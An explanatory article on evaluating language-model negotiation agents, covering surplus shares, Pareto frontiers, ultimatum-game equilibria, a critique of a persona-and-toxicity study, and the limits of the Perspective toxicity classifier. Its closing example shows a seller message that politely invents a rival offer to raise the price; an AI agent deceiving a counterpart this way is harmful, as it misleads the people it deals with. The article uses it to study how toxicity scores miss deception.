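# Testing how AI agents negotiate: payoffs, equilibria, hostile language and personality measures

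## Payoffs, equilibria and the basic bargaining test

An AI negotiation test is an experiment in which a language model bargains under fixed rules and a researcher scores the result. The agent is the model together with its instructions and any software that lets it make offers and decisions. The counterpart is the other side, which may be a second model, a person or a simple program. The principal is the person or firm for whom an agent bargains. Bargaining suits this kind of experiment because it requires both language and planning, and its outcome is a number. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason: a model that cannot keep to a price limit while a counterpart pushes against it for ten rounds will probably drop other instructions under pressure too.

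The method is older than language models. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to send him computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which betrayal earns a player more in any single round but mutual cooperation earns more over many. The winner was Anatol Rapoport's Tit for Tat, a very short program that cooperated first and then copied the other side's last move. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition later gave programs a standard setting for bargaining over several issues at once, without conversation and with payoffs the organisers fixed in advance. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, introduced ordinary language by collecting 5,808 negotiations between paid workers and training neural networks on them. By 2024 such training was optional, and Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How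 Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, gave general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 a prompt with the rules and let them bargain.

### One negotiation from start to finish

In the test that Bergemann and colleagues built, two language models bargain over a single item from a catalogue of Craigslist and Amazon listings. Before bargaining starts, each model receives a system prompt (instructions placed at the start of the conversation) that states its role, describes the item, gives the formula for its payoff and sets its reservation value, which is the highest price the buyer may pay or the lowest the seller may accept. Neither model sees the other's limit. The prompt also contains expert bargaining advice, such as to open aggressively and make concessions that get smaller, so the scores only measure how the models bargain with that advice.

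The seller posts a listing price, the buyer responds, and the two then take turns. On its turn, a model writes reasoning hidden from its counterpart, then issues up to three commands that the simulator executes. A model can make, accept or reject an offer, send a message, look up past market prices, or walk out. The negotiation ends when either side accepts an offer or walks out, or after ten rounds.

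The scoring depends on keeping offers separate from messages. If a buyer writes in free conversation that a similar bicycle sold for $70 last week, a person or another language model has to decide whether that is an offer, and either can get it wrong. With separate commands, the simulator can identify exactly which prices were binding.

### Dividing a surplus of 40

Suppose the buyer will pay up to 100 and the seller will accept 60 or more. Any price from 60 to 100 leaves both parties no worse off than they would be without a deal, and this range is the zone of possible agreement. The surplus, the total gain from a deal over no deal, is 100 − 60 = 40. The price has no effect on the size of the surplus, only on who gets it. At a price of 72:

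- the buyer gains 100 − 72 = 28, which is 28/40 or 70% of the surplus;
- the seller gains 72 − 60 = 12, which is 12/40 or 30%.

For a buyer's limit *b*, a seller's limit *s* and a price *p*, the buyer's share is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*) and the seller's share is (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*), which sum to one. Without a deal, both parties get zero.

A price of 55 would give the buyer 45, more than the whole surplus, and cost the seller 5. Bergemann and colleagues record such a deal as a violation by the seller and exclude it when calculating surplus shares. If the buyer's limit were 50, no price would suit both sides, and the right result would be no deal. Their tournament includes 200 such listings out of 600, which helps identify agents that agree to anything.

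Surplus share can mislead on its own because it covers only the negotiations that end in a deal. A principal's average earnings, as a fraction of the available surplus, equal the deal rate multiplied by the average share per deal. An agent that takes 70% of the surplus but closes only 60% of the feasible negotiations collects 42% of what was available, while one that takes 50% and closes 95% collects 47.5%. Training can also raise one number while lowering the other. When Bergemann and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on example negotiations, surplus share roughly doubled but the deal rate fell. A later round of reinforcement learning brought the deal rate back up but lost some of the gain in share.

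### Wasted value and the Pareto frontier

When price is the only issue, no deal inside the zone is wasteful, because moving the price from 72 to 75 helps the seller exactly as much as it hurts the buyer. Waste becomes possible when the parties bargain over several things that they value differently. Lewis and colleagues set up this kind of bargaining with a pool of books, hats and balls, with private point values that add up to 10 for each person.

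Suppose the pool holds one book, two hats and three balls. Ann values the book at 4, each hat at 3 and the balls at nothing. Ben values the book at 4, each ball at 2 and the hats at nothing. If Ann takes the book and one hat and Ben takes everything else, she has 7 points and he has 6. If Ben then gives Ann his hat, which is worth nothing to him, she has 10 points and he still has 6. Now neither can gain without the other losing. Deals with that property make up the Pareto frontier.

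The frontier shows only whether a deal wastes points. It doesn't determine who should get the book, since a deal worth 10 points to Ann and 6 to Ben is on it, and so is one worth 6 to Ann and 10 to Ben. Among the human pairs in the 2017 data, 76.9% of deals were on the frontier. In the other 23.1%, one person could have gained points without the other losing any, which is understandable because each person saw only their own values.

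### Equilibrium in a game with one offer

To judge whether an agent bargained rationally, a researcher needs a prediction of what rational players would do. The ultimatum game is one of the simplest bargaining games that provides one. In its single round, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, say $10. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way; if the responder rejects, both get nothing. The prediction depends mainly on the assumption, stated in *An introduction to game theory* (Osborne, 2004), that each person cares only about the money she receives and prefers more of it.

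A strategy in this game is a complete plan. The proposer's plan is a single offer. The responder's plan must cover every possible offer, for example "accept $5 or more, reject anything less". A best response is a plan that earns a player as much as possible against the other player's plan. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans that are all best responses to each other, so no player can gain by changing only its own plan.

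If the responder rejects anything under $5, the proposer's best response is to offer $5, which leaves him $5. An offer of $4 earns him nothing, and an offer of $6 leaves him $4. The responder cannot do better than accept the $5, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. The blog post *nash equilibria in ultimatum game* (2015) points out that any other offer can also be part of an equilibrium. The same argument works if the responder's minimum is $1 or $9. It even works at $10, because the proposer then gets nothing whatever he does, so offering $10 is no worse for him than offering less.

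The $5 equilibrium rests on a threat that the responder would have no reason to carry out. If the proposer did offer $3, she would be choosing between $3 and nothing. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such empty threats by requiring the players' plans to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points that the players never reach. One can find such an equilibrium by working backward from the last move. The responder accepts any positive amount and is indifferent about zero, so the proposer offers little or nothing. When offers must be in whole dollars, Collins's *Sequential games* finds two subgame-perfect equilibria: an offer of $1 to a responder who would reject $0, and an offer of $0 to a responder who would accept it. If the money can be divided into ever smaller amounts, only the equilibrium with the $0 offer remains, because the proposer could gain by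 lowering any positive offer.

Finding that two agents reached a Nash equilibrium in the ultimatum game is not very informative, because nearly every split, including an even one, qualifies. Subgame perfection gives a prediction specific enough for an experiment to refute. The same backward reasoning applies to longer exchanges of offers, where it gives a formula for the price based on how much each side loses from delay.

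### What people do

People do not play the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40.4% of the money and a mean rejection rate of 16.2%. In the first such experiment, from 1982, proposers offered 36.7% on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. Average offers by group range from 26% among 21 participants in Peru to 51% among 11 in Japan, though with groups that small some of the spread is surely noise. According to *Social preferences across different populations*, another meta-analysis, most proposers split the money equally and most responders reject offers of 20% or less.

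Either fairness or greed would produce many of the generous offers. If more than half of responders refuse $1, a proposer who offers it earns less than $4.50 on average. An even split, which responders seldom refuse, earns close to $5. A selfish proposer who knows how responders are likely to react will therefore often make the same offer as a kind one, so a researcher cannot infer the motive from the offer alone. Inferring an AI agent's strategy from its prices is difficult for the same reason.

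### Performance, rationality and resemblance

A researcher can use negotiation transcripts to measure how well an agent did, how far it was from a rational benchmark, or how closely it resembled people. Agents do well on one of these measures and poorly on another more often than one might expect.

An agent's performance is measured by its payoff, which depends on the counterpart. Taking 70% of the surplus from a weak bargainer may be a worse performance than taking 45% from a hard one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, removed that problem by testing every agent against the same simulated counterparts. Deal rates barely distinguished the stronger models. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the feasible negotiations and Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3%, but Doubao took 52% of the surplus per deal and Claude took 70%.

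How far an agent is from rational play depends on which benchmark the researcher picks. An equilibrium strategy assumes that both sides are rational, while a best response is the strategy that earns the most against the actual counterpart. These can differ widely. In the ultimatum game, offering $1 is equilibrium play but would be a poor strategy against real people. A tester can also measure an agent's exploitability, which is roughly how much a well-prepared opponent could take from it.

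The benchmark can also include losses that raw payoffs leave out, especially those from delay. If each round of waiting shrinks the value of a deal by 10%, a gain of 28 agreed two rounds late is worth 28 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 22.7. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, compared language-model agents with a computed benchmark of bargainers who update their beliefs about each other by the rules of probability. When the seller opened the negotiation, the agents reached agreement 99.4% of the time and realised 96.1% of the possible surplus. After discounting for delay, they kept 65.8%, compared with 92.9% for the benchmark, because they took about three rounds on average and the benchmark took one and a half.

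A model that matches the benchmark perfectly may only have memorised the answer. Bianchi and colleagues offered GPT-4 every possible division of 10 units, 20 times each. In the one-round ultimatum game it accepted practically any positive amount, as subgame perfection requires. They then added a turn, giving the first player the final say over a proposal from the second. Whoever decided last should still rationally have taken anything above zero, but GPT-4 accepted more often when the offer looked fairer. Its written reasoning in the one-round game had sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name, and Bianchi and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the textbook answer. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the result may not hold for its successors. Changing the game so that it looks unfamiliar but the textbook answer stays correct is still a good check.

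Resemblance to people is a separate measure, and in the 2017 experiment it did not guarantee a good score. Lewis and colleagues tested four versions of their agent, and the one trained only to imitate people wrote the most human-like messages. It was also too willing to compromise, and in talks with real people it averaged 4.7 points to their 5.8. Another version practised against a copy of the imitator and simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing what to say. It averaged 4.6 points to its human partners' 4.2, so it outscored them but earned no more than the imitator had. It averaged more points when talks succeeded (8.0, against the imitator's 6.2), but only 57.2% of its talks ended in agreement, compared with 76.5% of the imitator's. Which version bargained better depends on whether the principal wants a high score or a higher score than the other side.

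Besides payoffs, researchers use two kinds of measure from social science. Language scores rate the messages. A toxicity score, for example, is a classifier's estimate of how likely readers are to find a text rude or hostile. Personality scores rate the agent, usually through questionnaires on the Big Five traits that psychologists use for people (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). For both kinds, researchers have to establish construct validity, which means showing that the test measures what it claims to measure. A questionnaire that is valid for people may not be valid for a language model.

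## One experiment combining payoffs, equilibrium, personality prompts and toxicity scores

Noh and Chang (2024), in *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, applied payoffs, an equilibrium benchmark, personality prompts and toxicity scores to the same set of negotiations. They had copies of GPT-4-turbo bargain with each other, each acting out an assigned personality. The results, from May 2024, are out of date because newer models have replaced GPT-4-turbo. The design is still a useful template, partly because new experiments could easily repeat its flaws.

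### Ten personas and two games

A persona prompt instructs a model to act as if it had a given character. Noh and Chang used ten, one for the high end and one for the low end of each Big Five trait. Since both sides of every negotiation ran on the same model, differences between personas must come from the prompts, the order of moves or chance.

In 1,000 games the agents divided $100. In another 500 they divided a stock of apples, bananas and crepes, which the two sides valued differently. Each game lasted at most six rounds, and if the agents had not agreed by then, both got nothing. The agents also wrote reasoning that their counterparts did not see.

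Ten personas make 100 ordered pairings. If the games were spread evenly, each pairing played the $100 game ten times and the fruit game five times. The average for a whole persona therefore includes a decent number of games, but the result for a particular pairing does not. With five games, a single refusal changes the deal rate by 20 percentage points.

### Working backward from the sixth round

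The benchmark for the $100 game comes from the same backward reasoning as in the ultimatum game, again assuming selfish agents and whole-dollar offers.

1. The last round is an ultimatum game, so the agent making the offer keeps $99 and the other accepts $1.
2. One round earlier, the agent that will make the last offer can get $99 by waiting, so it refuses anything less. Its counterpart can only get $1 by waiting, so it has nothing to threaten with.
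3. The same holds in every earlier round. Whenever the agents settle, the one with the last offer gets $99 and the other gets $1.

The result is so lopsided because the money doesn't shrink as the agents wait. If it shrank each round, the agent with the last offer would lose money by holding out, and the other agent could demand a share of what an early deal saves. Without that loss, the benchmark determines the split but not the round in which the agents agree to it.

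The fruit game works the same way, except that the last proposer has to choose what to give up. The payoffs correspond to ten of each item. The apple agent gets 3 points per apple, 2 per banana and 1 per crepe, while the crepe agent gets 1, 2 and 3 respectively. All the items together are worth 60 points to either agent.

Suppose the apple agent makes the last offer. It only needs to offer a single item, because the crepe agent prefers any item to nothing. The apple agent would lose 3 points by giving up an apple, 2 by giving up a banana and 1 by giving up a crepe, so it offers one crepe and keeps the rest. It ends with 59 points and the crepe agent with 3. The crepe agent gets 3 points rather than 1 only because the item the apple agent values least is the one the crepe agent values most.

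### The whole frontier

The Pareto frontier starts at (60, 0), where the apple agent has everything, and follows the payoffs as that agent gives items away, beginning with those that lose it the fewest points for each point the other side gains. The crepes go first, because the apple agent loses 1 point on each and the other side gains 3. After ten crepes the payoffs are (50, 30). The bananas go next, at 2 points lost for 2 gained, which brings the payoffs to (30, 50). The apples go last, at 3 points lost for each point gained, which brings them to (0, 60). The frontier consists of the three straight segments joining these points, ignoring the small gaps that arise because the items are not divided.

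| Division | Apple agent | Crepe agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple agent takes everything | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Apple agent gives up one crepe (equilibrium) | 59 | 3 | 62 |
| Apple agent gives up all crepes | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Each takes its favourite, they halve the bananas | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Apple agent keeps only the apples | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Crepe agent takes everything | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| They halve every item | 30 | 30 | 60 |

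If the agents split every item evenly, each gets 30 points: 15 from its favourite item, 10 from the bananas and 5 from its least favourite. If the apple agent then trades its five crepes for the other agent's five apples, it loses 5 points and gains 15. The crepe agent gains just as much, so both end up with 40. The even split therefore misses a quarter of the 80 points available.

Noh and Chang mistakenly name only the middle segment of the frontier, where the total is 80. A deal at 59 to 3 is also efficient, because the crepe agent can't get another point unless the apple agent gives something up. But its total is only 62, so anyone using the middle segment as the test of efficiency would call it wasteful. Their example of a fruit offer, by contrast, is wasteful. It is worth 34 points to one side and 26 to the other, while another division would keep the first side at 34 and give the second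 46.

### More deals in the fruit game

The agents agreed in 64.3% of the $100 games and 89.0% of the fruit games. Purely selfish and rational players would have agreed in every game, because even one dollar or one crepe is better than getting nothing.

The gap of almost 25 percentage points is much too large to be chance with this many games. Noh and Chang attribute it to the more complex game, in which the two sides value the issues differently. The shape of the frontier makes that plausible, because it gives a greedy agent more room to find a partner. An agent that insists on $83 out of $100 leaves its counterpart $17. But an agent that insists on 50 of its 60 points, the same fraction, can leave its counterpart 30, as many as an even split of every item would have given.

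The two games differ in several ways at once, though. The fruit game has three issues instead of one, gives the agents opposed preferences, and is about food. Training data probably contains more about dividing $100 than about dividing crepes. A version of the fruit game in which both agents value everything the same would have separated the effect of having more issues from the effect of having something to trade.

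Aggressive bargaining also earned a smaller surplus in the fruit game than in the money game. I would again guess that the frontier is the reason, though the experiment doesn't test this. Beyond (50, 30), each additional point for the apple agent takes 3 points from the crepe agent, so greedy demands quickly hurt the other side.

### Refusing the last offer

In 64 of the 130 games that ran to a last offer, the agent receiving it refused. This count doesn't quite match the deal rate. Every refused last offer should be a failed game, but a deal rate of 89.0% across 500 fruit games leaves only 55 failures. Some of the discrepancy may come from how the games were counted, but the share of last offers refused is best taken as "about half".

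Half is high compared with rejection rates in ultimatum games. People reject about 16% of offers, and in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), a simulation built on language-model agents, the rejection rate peaked at 19.0% over ten repeated rounds. But those rates cover all offers, while the 130 games include only pairs of agents that had failed to settle in every earlier round. Stubborn pairs are overrepresented among them, which alone should raise the rejection rate.

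An agent might refuse an offer out of spite, although a refusal pays both sides zero and so puts neither ahead, or out of concern for fairness. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests reasoning models on classic experiments about human judgment, makes the standard point that turning down a low offer is irrational only if money is all that counts. Refusing can be the better choice if the responder also values fairness or self-respect. Some of the prompts in that study add an instruction to maximise the payoff, a simple check that would have helped here. Refusals that disappear under such an instruction probably came from what the agent was trying to achieve, while refusals that persist may mean the agent misunderstood the game.

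Misunderstanding is a plausible explanation because people have the same trouble. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (2002), Johnson, Camerer and colleagues ran a three-round bargaining game in which the equilibrium offer was $1.25 and an even split was $2.50. People offered $2.11 on average. Fairness can't explain most of the gap between that and the equilibrium, because offers were still $1.84 when the counterpart was a robot known to play the equilibrium. After a lesson in backward induction, offers to the robots dropped to $1.22. The experimenters also recorded which amounts people looked at on the screen and found that they did not view the rounds in the order backward induction requires.

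Playing against a machine removed about 27 of the 86 cents between actual and equilibrium offers, and instruction removed most of the rest. One could run the same two treatments on an AI agent in an afternoon. In 2026, the agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* recognised the structure of their bargaining problem but used rules of thumb instead of carrying out the equilibrium plan, so the question still applies to newer models.

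Poor lookahead could explain how two agents reached round six without a deal, but not why one would then refuse an offer. Round six is the last, so the agent has nothing to look ahead to and only has to see that something is more than nothing. A refusal there might instead come from a preference against the deal, an instruction to be tough, or losing count of the rounds.

### Two averages for the same persona

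Noh and Chang report payoffs by trait both with failed deals counted as zero and with them excluded (the payoff given agreement). Every deal in the $100 game divides exactly $100 between two agents, so the payoff given agreement must average $50 across the whole game. With failed deals included, the average is the agreement rate times $50, which is 0.643 × $50, or about $32.

For a single persona, the choice can change which agent looks like the better bargainer. Which games fail also matters. Suppose an aggressive agent plays ten games against pushovers and closes all of them at $80, then plays ten against another aggressive agent and closes only two, at $50. A moderate agent plays the same opponents and closes all ten games with the pushovers at $50 and eight of the ten with the aggressive agent at $45.

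- Given agreement, the aggressive agent averages $75 and the moderate one about $48.
- Over all twenty games, the aggressive agent averages $45 and the moderate one $43.

These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general. Leaving out failed deals mostly removes games against hard opponents, so the aggressive agent is scored mainly on how it does against soft ones.

Which average to use depends on what the principal gets if the negotiation fails. If the principal has no alternative, a failure is worth zero and the average over all games is the right one. If the principal could still get $30 elsewhere, the aggressive agent would be the better choice, because its average would rise to $57 and the moderate agent's only to $46.

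The pool of opponents also matters because payoffs given agreement must average $50, so one persona can be above that only if another is below. In Noh and Chang's head-to-head results, agents with low agreeableness exploited agreeable ones. The less agreeable agents would have had less success in a pool without an agreeable persona. "Exploited" here means only that one side took more than the other, which is different from exploitability in game theory.

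### Toxicity went with other traits

Noh and Chang also ran the agents' text through a toxicity classifier. The low-conscientiousness and high-neuroticism personas scored high. This is a little surprising, since one would associate rudeness with low agreeableness, which was also the trait that let agents take money from agreeable opponents. In their discussion, they nevertheless describe the aggressive personas as more toxic, which doesn't match the results by trait.

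If the results are right, the agents that wrote the most hostile text were not the ones best known for hard bargaining. But the classifiers scored the agents' private reasoning along with their messages, so an agent that reasoned angrily and then wrote a polite message would have counted as toxic, even though its counterpart saw only the message. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether rudeness helped or hurt, because some of it never reached the counterpart. Scoring the reasoning and the messages separately would have fixed this, and might have shown which personas wrote messages that didn't match their reasoning.

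### What the prompts asked for

The largest problem is in the persona prompts. The prompt for low agreeableness contains the words "aggressive", "competitive" and "rational", and the prompt for high agreeableness describes someone who "yields under conflict". When the first agent then takes money from the second, it is at least partly because both followed their instructions.

Noh and Chang associate low agreeableness with rational tendencies, meaning behaviour closer to the game-theoretic prediction. But a result obtained with a prompt that tells the model to be rational is hardly evidence that a disagreeable character makes it so. A test of the trait itself would describe it without mentioning bargaining, conflict or rationality, and then observe what the agent does with the $100.

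Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, ran a control of roughly this kind on newer models. Their agents haggled over consumer products as buyer and seller. For low agreeableness they used a standard set of adjectives from personality research, so that the agent was "very unkind", "very selfish", "very cold" and so on. They then tried a neutral description of a similar character as direct, candid, independent-minded and "skeptical of consensus". Each condition had 100 runs, and these are the deal rates:

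| Model | No persona | High agreeableness | Low agreeableness | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 71% | 1% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 26% | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 60% | 0% | 10% |

For GPT-4o, the harsh adjectives cut the deal rate by 36 points and the neutral wording cut it by 21. In all three models, more than half of the drop remained with the neutral wording, so the effect isn't only a reaction to harsh words. I would not call the remaining drop a pure personality effect either, because telling an agent to be sceptical of consensus also hints at whether it should agree to things.

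Keluskar and colleagues also checked whether agents with the harsh persona were simply refusing to negotiate. For comparison, they told another group of agents to keep making proposals but never accept one. GPT-4o agents with the harsh persona moved from their opening offer in 90% of runs, close to the 95% without a persona, whereas those forbidden to accept did so in only 63%. The persona apparently left GPT-4o willing to change its offers but unwilling to agree to a deal. In DeepSeek, by contrast, the persona cut the rate of movement to 47%, while the ban on accepting left it at 87%.

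*SOTOPIA-S4* (2025), a system for simulating social interactions, gives an even starker result. Simulated job candidates negotiated with an AI hiring manager, and those with high agreeableness reached a deal 95% of the time, while those with low agreeableness never did. The average payoff given agreement is therefore undefined for the low-agreeableness candidates.

Noh and Chang's disagreeable agents can't have been this extreme. If the fruit games were spread evenly over the pairings, 95 of the 500 involved at least one agent with low agreeableness. Only 55 games failed in total, so at least 40 of those 95 ended in a deal. Prompts meant to set a trait to the same level can evidently produce quite different bargainers, so comparisons of "low agreeableness" across papers may be unreliable.

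Besides the persona, Noh and Chang's instructions include an example turn in which a player lowballs. All ten personas got the same example, so it can't by itself explain the differences between them. But it may well have pushed every agent towards low opening offers, and perhaps contributed to the failed deals. It also undermines any claim about how GPT-4-turbo bargains by default. The experiment doesn't show whether built-in guardrails make the model fair unless a persona overrides them, as Noh and Chang suggest, because every run used a persona that was high or low on some trait. The obvious comparison would have been a run without personas, and with an even split or no offer in the example.

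### A regression that fits too well

To find out which traits mattered, Noh and Chang fitted a gradient-boosted regression, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. They then measured each trait's contribution using Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among its inputs. High openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism were associated with fair behaviour, and low agreeableness and low openness with rational behaviour.

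They report an r-squared of 0.924, meaning that the fitted model accounts for 92.4% of the variation in the outcome. They do not report how well it predicts games that it was not fitted to. Boosted trees are flexible enough to memorise a good deal of noise, so a high r-squared on the fitting data is close to what one would see whether or not the traits matter. Setting aside a fifth of the games and predicting those would have settled the question. (The paper also calls the same figure a correlation. An r-squared of 0.924 corresponds to a correlation of 0.96, while a correlation of 0.924 would mean an r-squared of only 0.85.)

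I also find the number suspicious because the regression leaves out the opponent's persona, and the head-to-head results suggest that who an agent faces matters a great deal. An agent's own persona takes only ten values, so by itself it can predict only ten averages. Any further predictive power has to come from the other inputs or from overfitting. Shapley values don't help here because they describe what the fitted model relies on, so if the model has memorised noise, they divide that noise among the inputs.

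### Personas and people

Noh and Chang caution that their personas may not match human traits. One later experiment tests this concern fairly directly, though whether personality measures are valid for language models at all is a larger question.

*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compares 248 human dialogues with dialogues between language-model agents. In the human dialogues, two people role-played a dispute over a refund, negative reviews and an apology after one of them bought a jersey online for a sick nephew. Pairs of agents played out the same dispute, with personality profiles drawn from the same distribution as the human ones. No Big Five trait was significantly related to the people's final scores, but more agreeable agents tended to score lower in all three models tested (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash).

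That fits the suspicion that a model told to be agreeable exaggerates how an agreeable person behaves, but two things weaken the comparison. With 248 dialogues, a modest effect among people could go unnoticed. Kwon and colleagues also made the apology more important to the more agreeable agents, following a pattern in the human data. Since an agent's score depends on how much it values what it gets, this choice alone could have produced some of the difference.

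There is also some evidence on the other side. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites an older study by Barry and Friedman in which agreeable people did worse when bargaining over a fixed sum, but not when there were gains to be made by trading. Noh and Chang's results show a similar pattern, with aggression bringing better results over $100 than over fruit. The resemblance may be less impressive than it looks, because the models' training data includes psychology literature. In *Sparks of Rationality*, most of the models rejected more ultimatum offers when prompted to be sad or disgusted, as people do, and the paper raises the possibility that this effect came from their training data.

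Vaccaro and Curhan still favour experiments with persona prompts, because an agent can be both very warm and very dominant thousands of times, which a person would struggle to keep up. They caution that an agent's visible warmth may not reflect anything like a human disposition, that moving from 60 to 70 on a prompted scale may not equal moving from 70 to 80, and that results may change with the underlying model. Noh and Chang tested only GPT-4-turbo, with one wording for each of their ten personas, so their findings are best treated as specific to those prompts and that model until someone repeats the games with other wordings and models.

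## Scoring hostile language in negotiation messages

The toxicity scores in *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* came from Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. The New York Times and other publishers used it to moderate reader comments, and researchers adopted it as a standard measure of rudeness. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw built the service for comment threads, which don't involve making offers, so its scores for negotiation messages need some care.

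### From human ratings to a number

To build a toxicity classifier, a developer asks people to read many comments and mark the toxic ones, then trains a model to predict those marks from the text. For a new message, the model returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely readers are to find it rude. A score of 0.8 rather than 0.4 means the model is more confident that people would object to the message, not that the message is twice as hostile or does more harm. A mild but obvious insult can easily score higher than a cruel remark that only its target would understand.

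Reading the score as a literal probability would also be a mistake, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a much higher share than in most real conversations. Even if a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity in that dataset (odds of 7 to 3), it would mean only about an 11% chance (odds of 7 to 57) in a batch of negotiation messages where one in twenty is toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers have nevertheless turned scores into yes-or-no labels at cut-offs such as 0.7, often without reporting the cut-off.

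Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but its annotators could mark a comment as toxic on either ground alone. The classifier's training labels therefore mix rudeness with the likelihood of driving people away. In bargaining, a counterpart may walk out over a blunt final offer that isn't rude, or stay after a rude one. A researcher who wants to know whether hostile messages drive counterparts away should count the walkouts, which the simulator records.

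Perspective also scores each text without the conversation around it, and it scores only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from Jigsaw's documentation. An ultimatum after that point would not affect the score. Noh and Chang's agents wrote their private reasoning at the end of each turn, so if Noh and Chang submitted whole turns, some of that reasoning may not have been scored.

### Errors, silent updates and a closing date

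Perspective's accuracy depends heavily on what researchers use it to detect. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its best F1 score against human judgments of incivility was 0.33 at any cut-off. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are truly uncivil with the share of uncivil texts that the classifier flags, so a classifier that achieved one third on both would score 0.33. Jigsaw did not design Perspective to measure exactly incivility, or hostility in a negotiation.

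Some errors depend on the writer's language or dialect. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, flagged African-American English disproportionately, and scored a Hindi insult at 0.10 but its English equivalent at 0.97. An agent bargaining in German could therefore be scored as more toxic than one making the same offers in English. Perspective also tends to flag replies that object to abuse, so an agent that complained about being called an idiot might get a high toxicity score.

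Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The same update changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. Perspective scores from two negotiation experiments run a year apart may therefore not be comparable, even with the same cut-off.

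Jigsaw will shut the service down after 31 December 2026 and won't help users move to an alternative, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped taking requests for access in February 2026, so as of October 2026 only existing users can use the service.

Someone who reruns Noh and Chang's games in 2027 will have to use a classifier other than Perspective. If the toxicity scores then differ, the cause could be the new agents or the new classifier. A researcher with access to Perspective could still separate the two by scoring old transcripts with it before the end of the year, saving the dated scores, and later scoring the same transcripts with the replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which researchers can compare with the scores of future classifiers. But the texts come from toxicity datasets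 and benchmarks, so a classifier that agrees with Perspective on them may still disagree on bargaining messages.

The obvious replacements also have problems. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and its developers warn that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name, and the problems with Perspective began with that kind of change.

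### Choosing between words, and asking a model

Zero-shot classification scores text against labels the model has had no training examples for, so it needs no training data about toxicity. A researcher gives a general language model a text and some candidate labels, and the model estimates how well each label fits. Noh and Chang used four pairs of labels: cooperative or competitive, fair or rational, submissive or assertive, and naive or cutthroat. In their regression, assertive text was associated with higher payoffs. Text closer to "rational" than "fair" was associated with lower payoffs overall but higher payoffs when the agents reached a deal.

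The method is easy to run and flexible, but its results depend a good deal on the choice of words. A well-argued case for an even split is both "fair" and "rational", but because the two scores in a pair are relative, a message can become more "rational" only by becoming less "fair". Noh and Chang report no comparison with human ratings, so the error rate of these labels is unknown. One simple test would be to replace "submissive" with "polite" and count how many messages move to the other side of the pair.

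The text they classified included the agent's acceptances and rejections. An agent whose game failed had usually spent several rounds refusing offers, and a classifier might well call that competitive or cutthroat. The label would then partly reflect the outcome that the regression uses it to predict, which may be another reason why the regression fitted so well.

The third approach is to give a language model a written rubric and ask it to rate the message for hostility or for qualities such as warmth and dominance. Unlike Perspective, the model can also read the earlier messages and the rules of the game. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma similarly take their definition of harmful text from a prompt. Hartmann and colleagues point out that whoever writes the prompt therefore controls the definition, and that researchers track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked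 versions of its model. They recommend publishing the prompt and settings of any model used as a judge.

A model rater's error rate depends on the model, the rubric and the kind of text. The natural check is to compare its ratings with people's, but people don't agree perfectly either. In *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026), seven annotators identified the emotion in messages from agents with assigned emotions, and their answers matched the assignment between 71.94% and 86.31% of the time. A rater that matched it every time would be detecting something that human readers don't see. Using a model to rate messages from its own family is also risky, because it may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote them.

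### A rude bargain and a polite lie

Suppose again that a seller will accept 60 or more for a bicycle and a buyer will pay up to 100. One seller writes, "Only a fool would haggle this long over a used bike. Take it for 65 and stop wasting my time." Another seller, who has no other buyer, writes, "Thank you for being so patient with me. Someone else has offered 94, so I'm afraid I can't go below 95."

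| | Rude message | Courteous message |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 65 | 95 |
| Buyer's share of the surplus | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Claims about the facts | None that affect the price | A false rival offer |
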